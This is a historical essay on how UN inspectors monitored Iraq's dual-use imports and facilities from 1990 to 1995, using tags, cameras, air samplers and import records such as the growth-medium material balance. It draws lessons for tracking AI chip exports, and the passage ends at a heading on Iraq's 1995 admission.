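# Monitoring Iraq's dual-use imports and facilities in the 1990s, and what it offers for tracking AI hardware

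## Iraq's weapons programmes, the 1991 ceasefire and the inspectors

From 1991 to 1998, UN inspectors worked in Iraq to uncover its chemical, biological, nuclear and long-range missile programmes, oversee their destruction, and keep Iraq from restarting them. To prevent a restart, they had to look for more than weapons. Iraq kept its ordinary industry, including refineries, vaccine plants and engineering workshops, and some of the equipment there could also be used to make weapons. The UN Security Council therefore had inspectors visit such sites continuously under Resolution 715 of 1991. Under Resolution 1051 of 1996, it also required Iraq and the states that sold to it to report shipments of such equipment in advance.

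The arrangement is relevant to AI chips, the processors that companies buy in large numbers to train and run advanced AI models. Like Iraq's dual-use imports, these chips are lawful goods that cross borders openly, but a buyer can use them in ways the seller's government wants to prevent. A government that wants to track them after sale has to learn where they went and what the buyer is doing with them, as the UN had to with Iraq's imports.

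### The embargo and the ceasefire

Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990. Four days later the UN Security Council's *Resolution 661* (1990) put both countries under an almost complete trade embargo. All states had to stop imports from Iraq and occupied Kuwait, stop their nationals from selling anything to either, and cut off money to the Iraqi government and to businesses there. The only goods exempt were supplies strictly for medical purposes and, in humanitarian circumstances, food. The Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which allows it to impose measures binding on every member state once it has found a threat to the peace or a breach of it.

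After a coalition led by the United States drove Iraq out of Kuwait, the UN Security Council set the terms of a formal ceasefire in *Resolution 687* of 3 April 1991. Twelve members voted for it, Cuba voted against, and Ecuador and Yemen abstained. The ceasefire would take effect only when Iraq officially accepted the terms, which it did on 6 April.

Paragraph 8 required Iraq to give up all its chemical and biological weapons, its stocks of agents, the components, and every facility for research, development, support and manufacture. Iraq also had to give up all ballistic missiles with a range of more than 150 kilometres, their major parts, and the plants that built or repaired them. Paragraph 12 did the same for nuclear weapons and material usable in them. Iraq had fifteen days to declare what it held and where. In its first declaration, on 18 April, it listed some chemical weapons and 53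 long-range missiles, and falsely denied having a biological weapons programme. According to a United Nations chronology of the inspections, Iraq admitted in March 1992 to another 89 missiles and to more chemical weapons, most of which it had destroyed the previous summer with no inspector present.

Unlike the Council's other restrictions, the missile ban applied only to missiles with a range above 150 kilometres. Iraq could go on designing, building and testing shorter-range missiles, and a factory that makes those has many of the people and tools it would need to make the forbidden kind. Someone would therefore have to monitor the factories for as long as the limit held.

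The Council kept the embargo in force but set different conditions for each part. Food could now go to Iraq on notice to a committee of the Council, and other essential civilian supplies could go if the committee did not object. The Council promised to review these restrictions on sales to Iraq every sixty days. Arms and the proscribed items, which Iraq could not have at all, stayed forbidden until the Council decided otherwise. Under paragraph 22, the ban on buying Iraqi goods, which in practice meant oil, would lapse once the Council had approved a scheme for paying war compensation out of Iraqi oil revenue and had agreed that Iraq had completed "all actions contemplated in paragraphs 8 to 13".

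This clause gave Iraq its main reason to put up with inspectors. It covered more than disarmament in the narrow sense, since two of the paragraphs it included, 10 and 13, provide for monitoring after the weapons had gone. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear activities around the world, therefore told Iraq that it would not report compliance until it could carry out its monitoring plan in full, as its *The Implementation of United Nations Security Council Resolutions 687, 707 and 715* (1994) records. Iraqi officials pressed for a date in March 1994, and the IAEA declined to give one.

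One weakness in the bargain was that a good inspection report did not guarantee an end to the embargo. The Council made that decision, and a single permanent member could block it. Iraq could also use the inspections as leverage. In the autumn of 1994 it set a deadline of 10 October for putting paragraph 22 into effect, threatened to stop cooperating with the inspectors, and began to move troops towards Kuwait. It withdrew them after the Council demanded it, but the oil embargo remained.

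### Who did what

Resolution 687 called for a new body, the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM), to deal with chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. UNSCOM answered to the Security Council. It began as a handful of officials borrowed from the UN Secretariat, and by May 1991 it had an Executive Chairman, a deputy and nineteen other commissioners. Most of its inspectors were specialists on loan from governments, which usually kept paying their salaries. Its first inspection team, which covered chemical weapons, went to Iraq in June.

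UNSCOM had to devise its procedures as it went along because it had very little to copy. Its successor, the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), took over its duties and archives in 1999. UNMOVIC's *Summary of the compendium of Iraq's proscribed weapons programmes* (2006) points out that in 1991 no international system of on-site inspection existed in any of UNSCOM's three fields. The treaty against biological weapons had no inspection provisions, diplomats were still negotiating the one against chemical weapons, and nothing of the kind existed for missiles. The methods of UNSCOM's first teams became templates for later teams.

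The inspectors had unusually strong legal rights. An exchange of letters between the UN and Iraq, in force from 14 May 1991, allowed them to go to any place in the country without notice, whether or not Iraq had declared it. They could copy records, photograph any item, interview staff, and take samples and send them abroad for analysis. Iraq often obstructed them, in breach of the agreement.

The Council gave the nuclear work to the IAEA, which had experienced inspectors and had already been checking declared nuclear material in Iraq before the war. Iraq had pursued a nuclear weapons effort despite these checks, so the Council let UNSCOM name additional, undeclared sites for the IAEA to inspect.

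A third body, the 661 Committee, handled trade. It was named after the resolution that imposed the embargo, and every member of the Security Council sat on it. Its original tasks were to examine reports on how the embargo was working and to ask states what they were doing to enforce it. Resolution 687 added the handling of food notices and of requests to send civilian goods. The committee's diplomats worked from documents, and neither resolution gave them inspectors or required them to share what they learned about shipments with UNSCOM or the IAEA. So at the start the committee dealt with goods on their way to Iraq, while UNSCOM and the IAEA dealt with goods already there.

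The Council had authority over all three, and only it could approve the plans, declare Iraq in breach and decide what would follow. It also made Iraq liable for the cost of the inspections, though for several years the money came largely from frozen Iraqi assets and government donations. UNSCOM's finances became secure only after Iraq agreed in 1996 to limited oil sales under UN control, with 0.8 per cent of the proceeds going to the inspectors.

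### Dual-use goods and where Iraq got them

An item is dual-use if it has both permitted civilian uses and prohibited weapons uses. The term covers materials and technology as well as equipment. A fermenter, a tank in which microbes multiply under controlled conditions, can make cattle vaccine or a biological weapons agent. A chemical reactor vessel can be used to make a pesticide or a nerve agent, and a good machine tool can cut parts for a pump or a missile. A long-range missile is a violation in itself, but an inspector who finds a fermenter has to ask what is growing in it and who ordered it.

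Iraq produced biological warfare agents at a plant that a foreign contractor had built to make foot-and-mouth disease vaccine. Its chemical weapons programme of the 1980s operated under the name of the State Establishment for Pesticide Production. According to UNMOVIC, the programme needed foreign contractors and therefore a cover story they would believe. The pesticide story was plausible because Iraq's growing farm sector had a real demand for pesticides.

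Iraq's chemical, biological and missile programmes depended heavily on foreign suppliers. UNSCOM and UNMOVIC established that between the mid-1970s and 1990 more than 200 of them provided major technology, equipment or materials that Iraq used directly in these programmes. About 80 branches of foreign banks took part in the payments, and dozens of shipping firms in the deliveries. Foreign contractors designed most of the chemical plants, though not as weapons plants. About 95 per cent of the precursor chemicals, the ingredients of Iraq's chemical agents, came from abroad. Some suppliers knew what their goods were for, while others did not know the purpose or the real buyer.

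*Iraq's Procurement Activities*, the chapter on purchasing in UNMOVIC's longer history, deliberately omits the names of companies and supplier countries. Dawn reported that Susan Wright, a research scientist at the University of Michigan, thought all five permanent members of the Security Council were probably on the list of suppliers, but she inferred this from their advanced chemical and biological industries rather than from the list itself.

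For most of this period Iraq could buy openly. Until the mid-1980s there were no international controls on exports of dual-use chemical and biological goods or of missile technology, and Iraqi agencies approached suppliers, signed contracts and opened letters of credit. Then, in 1984, UN investigators found that chemical weapons had been used in the war between Iran and Iraq, and a number of governments began to require licences for exports of certain chemicals. The Australia Group, an informal arrangement among states, started to coordinate such rules in 1985, and seven states founded the Missile Technology Control Regime, a similar arrangement for missiles, in 1987.

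These controls hampered Iraq's weapons programmes. Iraq told the inspectors that its chemical programme ran short of precursors and equipment, that its missile projects slowed, and that its biological programme failed to buy the fermentation equipment it wanted for a dedicated plant. But Iraq adapted, using methods that also appear in later smuggling cases. It turned to companies in countries that had no controls yet or did not apply them, and it bought more than it needed in case supplies tightened. Civilian bodies such as the state oil-refining organisation placed orders on behalf of the weapons programmes, and the ministries of agriculture, oil and health ordered laboratory equipment. Brokers in third countries obtained false end-user certificates, which state who will use the goods and for what, and had the cargo delivered to a neighbouring country for an Iraqi carrier to collect. Iraq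 acquired over 1,000 tons of precursor chemicals this way.

Iraq also tried to buy foreign suppliers. The website exportcontrols.info describes how a state can secretly acquire a foreign company and have it make or order sensitive goods, which is very hard to detect from outside. Iraq's use of this method in the 1980s is well documented only because Iraqi declarations to the IAEA, official British investigations and German court cases later revealed it.

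The most instructive of these adaptations did not involve a broker. After failing to import equipment for a dedicated biological plant, Iraq took most of what it used from civilian facilities at home, which had imported it earlier for legitimate purposes. A licensing officer who checked those earlier purchases would have found them in order. The export papers could not have shown the later change of use, and only someone who had been on site, or had heard from someone who had, was likely to notice it.

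Factory visits have the opposite weakness, because an inspector sees only what is in the plant that day. An inspector who doesn't know how many vessels Iraq bought has no reason to notice that one has been moved to another site. Foreign sales records helped fill this gap. A purchase leaves records with the manufacturer, the bank, the shipper and the customs offices on the way, and Iraq could not clear these out as it could its own files. Using detailed data from former suppliers, UNSCOM's inspectors identified dozens of pieces of chemical-processing equipment that Iraq had bought for its weapons programme and not declared. They also found that Iraq was more forthcoming when it could not tell how much they already knew, and it sometimes named suppliers they had never heard of.

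The records also had gaps. Some governments and firms were unwilling to reveal how much they had helped Iraq, and in 1999 UNSCOM was still waiting for replies from several governments, according to a United Nations document from that year. UNMOVIC concluded that licensing exports based on end-user certificates, without site visits, could not fully solve the problem. It thought real confidence required effective controls by all potential suppliers, an international system for reporting dual-use shipments, and on-site verification. As an inspection body, UNMOVIC could be expected to favour inspection, but the 1980s are good evidence that licensing alone was not enough, since Iraq faced licensing without inspectors in those years and kept its programmes going.

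### Removing weapons and watching for their return

Resolution 687 gave the inspectors two distinct jobs. The first was to get rid of what Iraq already had. Between 1991 and 1994 UNSCOM supervised the destruction of 22,000 filled chemical munitions and over 16,000 empty ones, 690 tons of chemical agents, more than 3,000 tons of precursors and over 100 major items of production equipment. In principle, the inspectors could finish this job once the amounts destroyed matched the amounts Iraq had made or imported, provided the figures had not been falsified.

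The second job, which UN documents call ongoing monitoring and verification, has no such end, because it covers industry that Iraq was entitled to keep. The IAEA's calendar for February 1994 includes both jobs. On 12 February the last declared nuclear material usable in weapons left Iraq by air. During an inspection that ended on 11 February, an IAEA team had put a surveillance system into service in a workshop full of large machine tools, which were staying in Iraq, so that the agency could see what kind of parts they were working on.

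In practice the jobs depended on each other. Iraq asked the IAEA that same month to release equipment from three sites of its former nuclear programme for other uses, and any machine released this way then had to be monitored. The monitors also needed a solid knowledge of what Iraq had hidden before to judge what a laboratory might be hiding. In the first years many of UNSCOM's specialists stayed for only a few months, and by 1993 UNSCOM had recognised that this was too short to gain that knowledge.

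Resolution 687 gave the Secretary-General, working with UNSCOM, and the head of the IAEA 120 days to draw up separate plans for ongoing monitoring. The Security Council approved both plans in October 1991 in Resolution 715.

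## Monitoring inside Iraq, 1991 to 1995

Belgium, France, Romania, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States sponsored the United Nations' *Draft resolution* (1991) on monitoring Iraq. The Security Council adopted it unanimously as Resolution 715 on 11 October 1991. The resolution approved two monitoring plans. It ordered UNSCOM to carry out the plan for chemical weapons, biological weapons and missiles, and asked the head of the IAEA to carry out the nuclear plan with UNSCOM's help. Iraq rejected both plans for two years. After Iraq accepted them, UNSCOM took another sixteen months to declare its monitoring system operational.

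### What the plans demanded

UNSCOM's plan (S/22871/Rev.1) required Iraq to declare its dual-use activities, sites and items by 10 November 1991, and to report by then which laws it had passed to carry out the Council's demands. Iraq then had to update the declaration every 15 January and 15 July and answer UNSCOM's questions in between. Separately, it was already required to give a full account of its past weapons programmes. Iraq was two years late when UNSCOM restated the timetable in the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1993).

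Iraq also had to make it a crime for anyone under its control to do what the Council had forbidden. UNSCOM discussed a draft decree with Iraqi officials in 1994 and suggested keeping the technical lists in regulations, which a government can amend faster than a law. UNSCOM also wanted the decree to make clear that nobody would be punished for cooperating with inspectors. By April 1995 a revised draft was still awaiting approval by the Revolution Command Council, Iraq's highest governing body.

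Resolution 715 did not change the inspectors' right of access, and it confirmed that UNSCOM would continue to choose additional sites for inspection and overflight. The UN's earlier agreement with Iraq also allowed inspectors to install equipment for "observation, inspection, testing or monitoring activity", wording that became important in 1993.

Annexes to each plan listed the items that Iraq had to declare. UNSCOM could revise its annexes after informing the Council, so it needed no new vote when technology or knowledge changed. It did so in March 1995, after Iraqi officials and exporting governments had asked for more exact technical descriptions. Although the legal limit on missile range was 150 kilometres, UNSCOM monitored every type with a range above 50 kilometres that Iraq used, or could adapt, to hit targets on the ground. Iraq had previously extended the range of imported missiles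 using quite simple techniques.

The nuclear plan was based on a stricter ban. The United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1991) of 1 August gave the Council the IAEA's first version, which covered only the nuclear paragraph of the ceasefire resolution. The revised version of 20 September, in the United Nations' *Note du Secrétaire général* (1991), also covered parts of Resolution 707, which the Council had adopted in the meantime. Resolution 707 required Iraq to stop all nuclear activity except the use of radioactive isotopes in medicine, farming and industry. Iraq therefore had far less lawful nuclear work than lawful chemistry or microbiology in which to hide forbidden work.

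The IAEA faced the same difficulty as UNSCOM with general-purpose machinery. Flow-forming machines, which press metal into thin-walled tubes, can serve a uranium enrichment plant or a missile factory, and both bodies monitored them. When Iraq asked to move a machine tool with possible nuclear uses, the IAEA judged the request against the old nuclear programme, and UNSCOM then checked it against all the weapons programmes before deciding. The IAEA also looked for traces of nuclear activity in the environment, using UNSCOM helicopters to collect river and surface water from Zakho, near the Turkish border, to the Basra area in the far south.

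### Iraq's refusal and the cameras

Iraq said the plans were unlawful. A speaker who was evidently Iraq's delegate, quoted in the United Nations record of the Council meeting that approved them, called the monitoring plan "a new type of occupation" that would dominate every aspect of life in the country by remote control, and warned that the states supporting it might be its next victims.

Some of this was accurate. The plans had no end date, they covered breweries, universities and fertiliser works, and no other state was inspected on such terms. Iraq wanted its duties to be closer to those in the multilateral conventions other states had signed. It also wanted to replace UNSCOM's aircraft with its own, which would have let it know every flight's destination in advance.

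Iraq accepted Resolution 687 but treated monitoring as a separate matter. In the summer of 1993 it tried to limit inspections, interviews and photographs to what it considered "687-related" and to keep inspectors out of sites it called civilian. Its legal case was weak, because paragraph 10 of that resolution already provided for monitoring. Iraq also seems to have been bargaining as much as arguing law. It told UNSCOM that it would acknowledge Resolution 715 if it were convinced that full monitoring and the lifting of the oil embargo would start in parallel. Rolf Ekéus, UNSCOM's Executive Chairman, replied that Iraq could not attach conditions to a binding Security Council decision.

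Meanwhile UNSCOM carried out what inspections it could, calling this interim monitoring. One team monitored Iraq's missile factories from March to May 1993. In June, another examined precision machine tools at 11 sites, looking for machines that could make parts for gyroscopes or liquid-fuel engines. Iraq handed over information about its dual-use sites in July 1992 and February 1993, and updated it in October 1993. UNSCOM welcomed the data but refused to accept it as the declaration the plan required, because Iraq had provided it voluntarily rather than under Resolution 715 and could stop doing so.

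The dispute became most serious over two stands where Iraq test-fired rocket motors, at Yawm al Azim and Al Rafah. On 28 May 1993, UNSCOM told Iraq that it wanted to install remote-controlled cameras there to check that Iraq was not testing motors for forbidden missiles. Its technicians arrived on 4 June. Four days later, an Iraqi under-secretary for foreign affairs wrote that the request fell outside Resolution 687 and belonged to matters still under discussion. He asked UNSCOM to postpone the cameras, and monitoring in general, until both sides had jointly reviewed those matters. UNSCOM proposed sealing the essential equipment instead, so that Iraq could not use it without giving notice. Iraq then refused entry to the experts who came to attach the seals.

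Ekéus went to Baghdad in July, and Iraq agreed to let UNSCOM install the cameras but not switch them on. Talks opened in New York on 31 August, and UNSCOM and the IAEA took the Iraqi delegation through the plans in detail. According to the IAEA report on the talks, they described how monitoring would work once relations were normal, and told the Iraqis that Iraq could make it less intrusive by being open and cooperative. Iraq accepted most of the methods, but the cameras were still off when the talks ended, although UNSCOM had warned that any further dialogue depended on them. Iraq gave in on 23 September, and UNSCOM activated the cameras two days later. The obstruction of that summer, including almost weekly trouble over aerial photographs and some attacks on UNSCOM property, stopped at about the same time.

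Iraq formally accepted Resolution 715 on 26 November 1993. An Iraqi account, *The Ongoing Monitoring System*, dates the acceptance to October and describes it as a response to UNSCOM's commitments to observe Iraq's sovereignty, dignity and security. UNSCOM had explained how it meant to use its rights, but nothing in its reports suggests that it gave up any of them.

Iraq also kept bargaining over oil after accepting monitoring. UNSCOM reported in the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1994) that in March 1994 Deputy Prime Minister Tariq Aziz accused it of acting under the influence of one member state and threatened to end cooperation unless UNSCOM set a date for lifting the embargo. UNSCOM, like the IAEA, set no date. Its teams in Iraq noticed no change in the help they received, and in April Iraq asked for new talks and publicly promised to keep cooperating.

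### How a site came under monitoring

UNSCOM had carried out 44 inspections in the thirty months before Iraq accepted monitoring. In the next ten months it began or completed 29, all but five of them to set up monitoring. Its teams now had to inspect industries they had never visited, and when governments could not supply the right specialists, it recruited them from private companies.

The steps were much the same for missiles, chemicals and biology, and a vaccine plant can serve as an example. In the United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General on the Status of the Implementation* (1994), UNSCOM did not name individual vaccine plants, but it described its inspections in enough detail to follow such a plant through each step.

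UNSCOM began the process in December 1993 by giving Iraq standard forms that asked about each biological site's activities, equipment, imports and exports, and technical expertise. Iraq returned them for 35 sites in January 1994, with some questions not fully answered, and UNSCOM issued a revised form in March. Some of the gaps may not have been deliberate. The National Monitoring Directorate, the Iraqi agency that compiled the declarations, needed answers from people at sites that had never dealt with UNSCOM, and one set of declarations ran to more than 2,000 pages.

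In April a team visited the 35 declared sites and two more that UNSCOM had picked. They included vaccine plants, breweries, medical and veterinary laboratories, and a producer of castor oil, which is made from beans that contain the poison ricin. These visits, which UNSCOM called baseline inspections, were meant to determine whether a site needed monitoring and, if so, which items to tag and where to put instruments.

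The inspectors also found that Iraq's declarations often did not match what they saw. They found equipment that Iraq should have declared, and one Iraqi declaration contradicted another. In June and July another team visited 35 more sites, some of them undeclared, and concluded that eight of the undeclared sites also needed monitoring.

Inspectors came to the plants at the end of May and tagged 330 items at about 31 sites in eleven days. They stuck tamper-proof, bar-coded tape on each important piece of equipment, photographed it close up, and entered its description and code in a database. Later inspectors could then check whether a tagged item, such as a fermenter in a vaccine plant, was still in place. UNSCOM also drew up a procedure under which Iraq would give 30 days' notice before moving or altering a tagged item, and could go ahead if UNSCOM did not object.

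This part of the system did not work smoothly at first. Iraq had sent no notices by October 1994, but UNSCOM reported in April 1995 that items had been moved between inspections without its knowledge. Inspectors also found that some tags were damaged or missing. At the end of September 1994, a team returned to about 50 sites, including vaccine plants, to repeat the inventory and find out what had happened to the tags. Inspectors could use an intact tag to locate a vessel, but not to learn what was growing in it.

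UNSCOM adapted the method for the other weapons. Chemical inspectors tagged about 240 pieces of production equipment that Iraq had bought for its old weapons programme. UNSCOM had about 40 of them destroyed and asked Iraq to describe a permitted use for the rest. Missile inspectors tagged more than 1,300 operational missiles and recorded each type's measurements, with photographs of its main parts. Up to three times a year, UNSCOM selected as many as one in ten of the missiles, and Iraq had to gather them so that inspectors could check whether anyone had modified them to fly further. The first three checks found no modifications.

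UNSCOM then wrote a file for each site, called the monitoring and verification protocol. In the summer of 1994 it tested its draft format for biological sites at four locations, including a vaccine producer. The main team followed between 25 July and 8 September, making three ten-day trips to Iraq and spending six days in Bahrain after each one to write up its findings. Each protocol covered the site's layout and organisation, its processes and equipment, Iraq's declarations about it, its dealings with other organisations, and the results of earlier visits. It also contained questionnaires and instructions for the inspectors who would do the routine monitoring.

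These protocols made up for the rapid turnover of UNSCOM's borrowed experts. An inspector new to a vaccine plant could read its protocol to learn what the last team had seen there and what to ask about. By October 1994, UNSCOM planned about 75 protocols for biological sites, 50 for chemical sites and 30 for missile sites.

Instruments came next, but only at some sites. A typical camera system in a missile factory had a recorder, a power unit, a transmitter that sent the pictures to Baghdad and, where necessary, a sensor to trigger it. In August 1994 specialists visited five biological facilities and concluded that cameras would usefully supplement inspections there. By April 1995 UNSCOM was monitoring about 80 biological sites and had 24 cameras at five key ones. Sixteen of the cameras were at Al Hakam, which Iraq described as an animal-feed plant but which UNSCOM suspected had earlier served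 a military purpose. An ordinary vaccine plant probably had no camera, so monitoring there depended on visits.

UNSCOM also monitored chemical plants with air samplers, which drew air through tubes that retained traces of chemicals. It installed the first four in March 1994 at Muthanna, the former centre of Iraq's chemical weapons programme. They ran on solar power, took samples at intervals around the clock, and needed fresh tubes every 30 days. A small weather station alongside them recorded wind, temperature and humidity, because wind data help show which building a trace came from. At first the tubes went to laboratories abroad. From the end of February 1995 UNSCOM could analyse them in Baghdad and detect chemicals at parts per billion, though it was still modifying the samplers to make them more reliable.

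Resident inspectors then made repeated visits, which in the biological field could come with or without notice. They could read a plant's records, interview its key staff, take samples, and update the inventory. They also visited unlisted sites to check that nobody had installed equipment there that required monitoring. UNSCOM flew a high-altitude U-2 over Iraq once or twice a week, and its helicopter team, which always arrived unannounced, had been photographing sites since June 1992. Before visiting a plant, inspectors could check the helicopter team's photographs for buildings added since the previous visit.

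The cycle started again with each new declaration, which Iraq owed every January and July. UNSCOM could compare the declaration with the tags, pictures and inspectors' notes, and revise the protocol. The method depended on Iraq declaring honestly and left inspectors to fill the gaps. In biology the gaps were so large that in December 1994 UNSCOM began interim monitoring before it had a reliable baseline, and sent special teams to audit the ten sites with the most contradictory information. The teams examined the records of the organisations that imported and maintained equipment, and asked who reported to whom. This worked better than waiting for Iraq to declare honestly, but it took so many people that UNSCOM could do it at only a few sites.

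### The Baghdad Centre

All this needed a permanent base. UNSCOM's existing Baghdad office, in the Ishtar Sheraton Hotel, mainly provided logistics for visiting teams, which travelled through Bahrain. In February 1994 the office's chief looked for a secure place to receive pictures from the missile cameras and recommended the Canal Hotel, a former training hotel that the UN had occupied since the 1980s. Ekéus approved a plan to take 15 rooms on the second floor. The IAEA's monitors and other operations also needed space, and by the autumn 49 rooms were behind security doors.

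Iraq agreed to the site in May and did much of the construction. In June it put up a 92-metre antenna mast within two weeks so that signals from distant sites could reach the building. Between 8 August and 17 September, a construction bureau chosen by the Iraqi government rebuilt the rooms, supervised by engineers from a government that supported UNSCOM. Because Iraq had rebuilt the rooms where UNSCOM would keep its most sensitive information, UNSCOM had security experts inspect the premises when the work ended and planned its own locks, doors and surveillance cameras.

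Göran Wallén, a retired Swedish rear admiral, was the first director of the Baghdad Monitoring and Verification Centre. He took over UNSCOM's operations in the city on 1 August 1994. Four missile experts arrived on 17 August and made more than 40 visits in their first weeks. The IAEA (1995) dates its own continuous presence in Iraq from the inspection that began on 22 August. Four chemical experts followed on 2 October, and interim biological monitoring started on 1 December. The Centre had about 80 people, including photographers, medics, communications staff, interpreters and a German army helicopter unit.

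Governments lent the experts for at least 90 days, and UNSCOM hoped that many would return for several tours. It also had to enlarge its New York office, where analysts compared Iraq's declarations with the inspectors' findings. The number of technical experts there rose from 12 at the end of 1993 to 23 in September 1994. UNSCOM had only one biologist in October 1993, a sign of how little attention the subject had received, and five a year later.

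Funding was the weakest part of the arrangement because it still came in instalments. UNSCOM and the IAEA estimated that they would need $25 million for 1995, even though governments paid the experts' salaries and provided the equipment. As of April 1995, UNSCOM had identified funds for only the first half of the year, and it warned the Council that it would have to start shutting down without more money.

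### Operational in April 1995

UNSCOM called its system "provisionally operational" in October 1994. It dropped the word "provisionally" in the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995), dated 10 April, which gave the following figures for the three weapons fields.

| | Missiles | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 32 baseline inspections | 57 sites inspected in 1994, then 17 universities and institutes and 5 military depots | some 80 sites under monitoring |
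| Cameras | 41 at 15 sites | 30 at 6 sites | 24 at 5 sites and locations |
| Other instruments | none listed | 15 air samplers at 8 sites | none listed |
| Visits by Baghdad-based groups since October 1994 | 178 | 70 | 51, to 20 sites |

UNSCOM argued that every part of the monitoring system that did not depend on a further Council decision was now in place and working. It had finished the protocols for the key sites, the cameras were sending pictures to Baghdad, and resident inspectors were at work in each field. It also stated that Iraq had cooperated fully in setting the system up. In June 1994 UNSCOM had told the Council that it needed both to have accounted for all of Iraq's banned capabilities and to have a monitoring system that could deter or detect an attempt to revive them. An operational system met at most the second requirement. UNSCOM added that the system would remain incomplete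 until the Council approved a way of tracking dual-use imports.

UNSCOM said of its monitoring methods in both reports that "no one of these elements on its own would suffice", but that together they should form the most comprehensive international monitoring system in the history of arms control. At the vaccine plant, for example, an aerial photograph would not show a change inside the building, a camera could show a fermenter running but not what was in it, and a sample could identify the contents on one day only. To hide forbidden work, Iraq would have to evade all three methods at once and keep its paperwork consistent.

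The other premise was that monitoring depended on a full account of Iraq's past programmes. UNSCOM needed this history to know which machines to tag and where to look. It reasoned that inspectors inside Iraq should concentrate on techniques that Iraq had already mastered, because Iraq could use those again without help, while checks at the border should focus on items that Iraq had never learned to make and would have to import.

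One example was UDMH, a rocket fuel that improves the performance of liquid-fuel engines. Iraq had looked into making and using it from 1987 but claimed that it had never experimented with it. UNSCOM had information to the contrary. If Iraq had learned to design engines for the fuel, UNSCOM would have to change what it monitored in the missile field.

UNSCOM was fairly confident about missiles and believed it was monitoring all the equipment it should. It was less certain about Iraq's past production of chemical weapons. On 25 March 1995 Iraq submitted a new declaration that reduced the amount of chemical agent it claimed to have made by 290 tons, and UNSCOM could not definitively account for enough ingredients to make at least 200 tons of the nerve agent VX. It still judged that its chemical monitoring system, combined with effective import monitoring, should prevent Iraq from making chemical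 weapons again.

UNSCOM could not offer the same assurance about biology. Iraq still said that it had never had a biological weapons programme, only ten researchers who had studied three bacteria at one site from 1986 to 1990. UNSCOM did not believe this, mainly because Iraq had imported far more bacterial growth medium than its hospitals could use. UNSCOM told the Council that its biological monitoring was under way, but that it could not be sure of covering every site that needed monitoring.

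## What import records revealed in 1995

Iraq's purchase of growth medium, a nutrient mix used to grow bacteria, did more than any other purchase to make UNSCOM distrust its biological declarations. Hospital laboratories use small amounts to identify infections, while a plant making anthrax or botulinum toxin needs it in bulk. In 1988 Iraq's Technical and Scientific Materials Import Division (TSMID) imported nearly 39 tons.

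UNSCOM and Iraq argued about this medium during the first half of 1995, until Iraq admitted that it had made biological weapons agents. Later that year UNSCOM investigated Iraq's purchase of gyroscopes for long-range missiles, but that purchase came to light in a different way.

### The missing growth medium

Foreign governments supplied much of what UNSCOM knew about Iraq's purchases, and the Washington Institute considered UNSCOM's discretion with such information crucial to its success. UNSCOM named no seller when it described the growth medium case in an April 1995 United Nations report. By then Iraq had admitted the purchase and disputed only its purpose. It said that TSMID had bought the medium for the Ministry of Health, for use in hospital laboratories, and that the strange quantities and packaging were a one-time mistake.

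UNSCOM checked this story against Iraq's own figures. Iraq had declared that its hospitals used less than 200 kilograms of all such media a year between 1987 and 1994. At that rate the 1988 imports would have lasted more than 190 years, but the manufacturer guaranteed them for only four or five. Medium also spoils quickly once opened, so hospitals normally get it in packs of 0.1 to 1 kilogram, while TSMID's came in drums of 25 to 100 kilograms. TSMID had not ordered the kinds that hospitals use most, and the kinds it ordered were suitable for producing anthrax and botulinum toxin.

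The claim of a single mistake did not hold up either. UNSCOM had information that Iraq bought more medium in 1989 and 1990, and it found evidence in Iraq of further supplies in large packages. The Ministry of Health also kept placing its usual small orders through its own import division. The ministry bought a few kilograms of two media only months after TSMID had bought 2¼ tons of the same media.

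UNSCOM then calculated what it called a material balance, which works like a stock check. An owner who took in 39 tons must either still have them or be able to show where they went.

| Growth medium imported by TSMID in 1988 | Tons (rounded) |
|---|---|
| Imported | 39 |
| Less use that Iraq could document | 0 |
| Less stock found in Iraq | 22 |
| Unaccounted for | 17 |

The 22 tons were still in their large packages, and UNSCOM put them under monitoring. The figure for use is zero because Iraq had no genuine records of any. It said it had sent the other 17 tons to hospitals in 1989, in the original drums, and that rioters had destroyed all of it after the Gulf War, along with the paperwork. On this account, Iraq had sent no medium to regions without riots, such as Baghdad. Nor had it resupplied the hospitals that lost theirs, although it still had tons of the same medium in good condition.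 It first produced papers showing that a Ministry of Health store had received the medium and passed some of it on, but later admitted that it had "recreated" them. Even if UNSCOM had accepted seven years of hospital use at 200 kilograms a year, that would have explained only 1.4 tons and left more than 15 missing.

A material balance cannot show what happened to the missing goods. The medium might have spoiled or been sold, and UNSCOM said only that there was a high risk that Iraq had used some of it to make biological agents. But the figures showed that Iraq's own explanation was untenable, and Iraq had no other.

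Other TSMID orders supported the same conclusion. When UNSCOM confronted it with evidence, Iraq admitted buying four machines in 1989 that can fill munitions or containers with bacterial agent. It said they were for a biopesticide project at Salman Pak, the site of its declared military research, but it had never before declared such a project there. That same year, TSMID bought a spray dryer that could turn bacterial slurry into particles of 1 to 10 microns, a size suited to spreading a biological weapon but not to making biopesticides. A foreign supplier also confirmed that TSMID had tried to order anthrax strains known to be suitable for weapons, which Iraq flatly denied. This evidence could hardly have come from anyone but the supplier, because an unfilled order leaves nothing in the country for inspectors to find.

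### What inspectors knew about Al Hakam

None of these purchases showed where Iraq had used the medium. UNSCOM mainly suspected Al Hakam, where it had already put most of its cameras for biological monitoring. Iraq insisted that it had built the plant only to make animal feed from microbes. UNSCOM was more suspicious of why Iraq had built the plant than of what was going on there in 1995.

Some of the evidence came from the site itself. The building Iraq called an animal house had fine filters on the incoming and outgoing air, which make sense for experiments with infectious agents but are unnecessary in a feed plant. The layout and guards were more like those of a military facility. Iraq said it had meant Al Hakam to be one of the world's largest plants of its kind, yet it could not point to any public announcement about it, and no foreign contractor or supplier had ever visited.

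A potential supplier told UNSCOM that Iraq had ordered a similar filter system for the laboratory building at Al Hakam. Iraq denied this, and when UNSCOM asked for the ventilation plan, it said that page of the plans was lost. Iraq had also bought a fermenter for Al Hakam with an end-user certificate that named a different site and organisation, and it had given similar false information to import spare parts. Only someone who knew both what the certificate claimed and where the machine was could detect such a deception.

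This evidence made a strong case that Iraq had not designed Al Hakam to make animal feed, but UNSCOM could not yet prove that anyone had made weapons agents there. More visits and cameras would probably not have settled the question because, by Iraq's later account, it had made the agents in 1989 and 1990, before any UN inspector arrived.

### Iraq's admission of 1 July 1995

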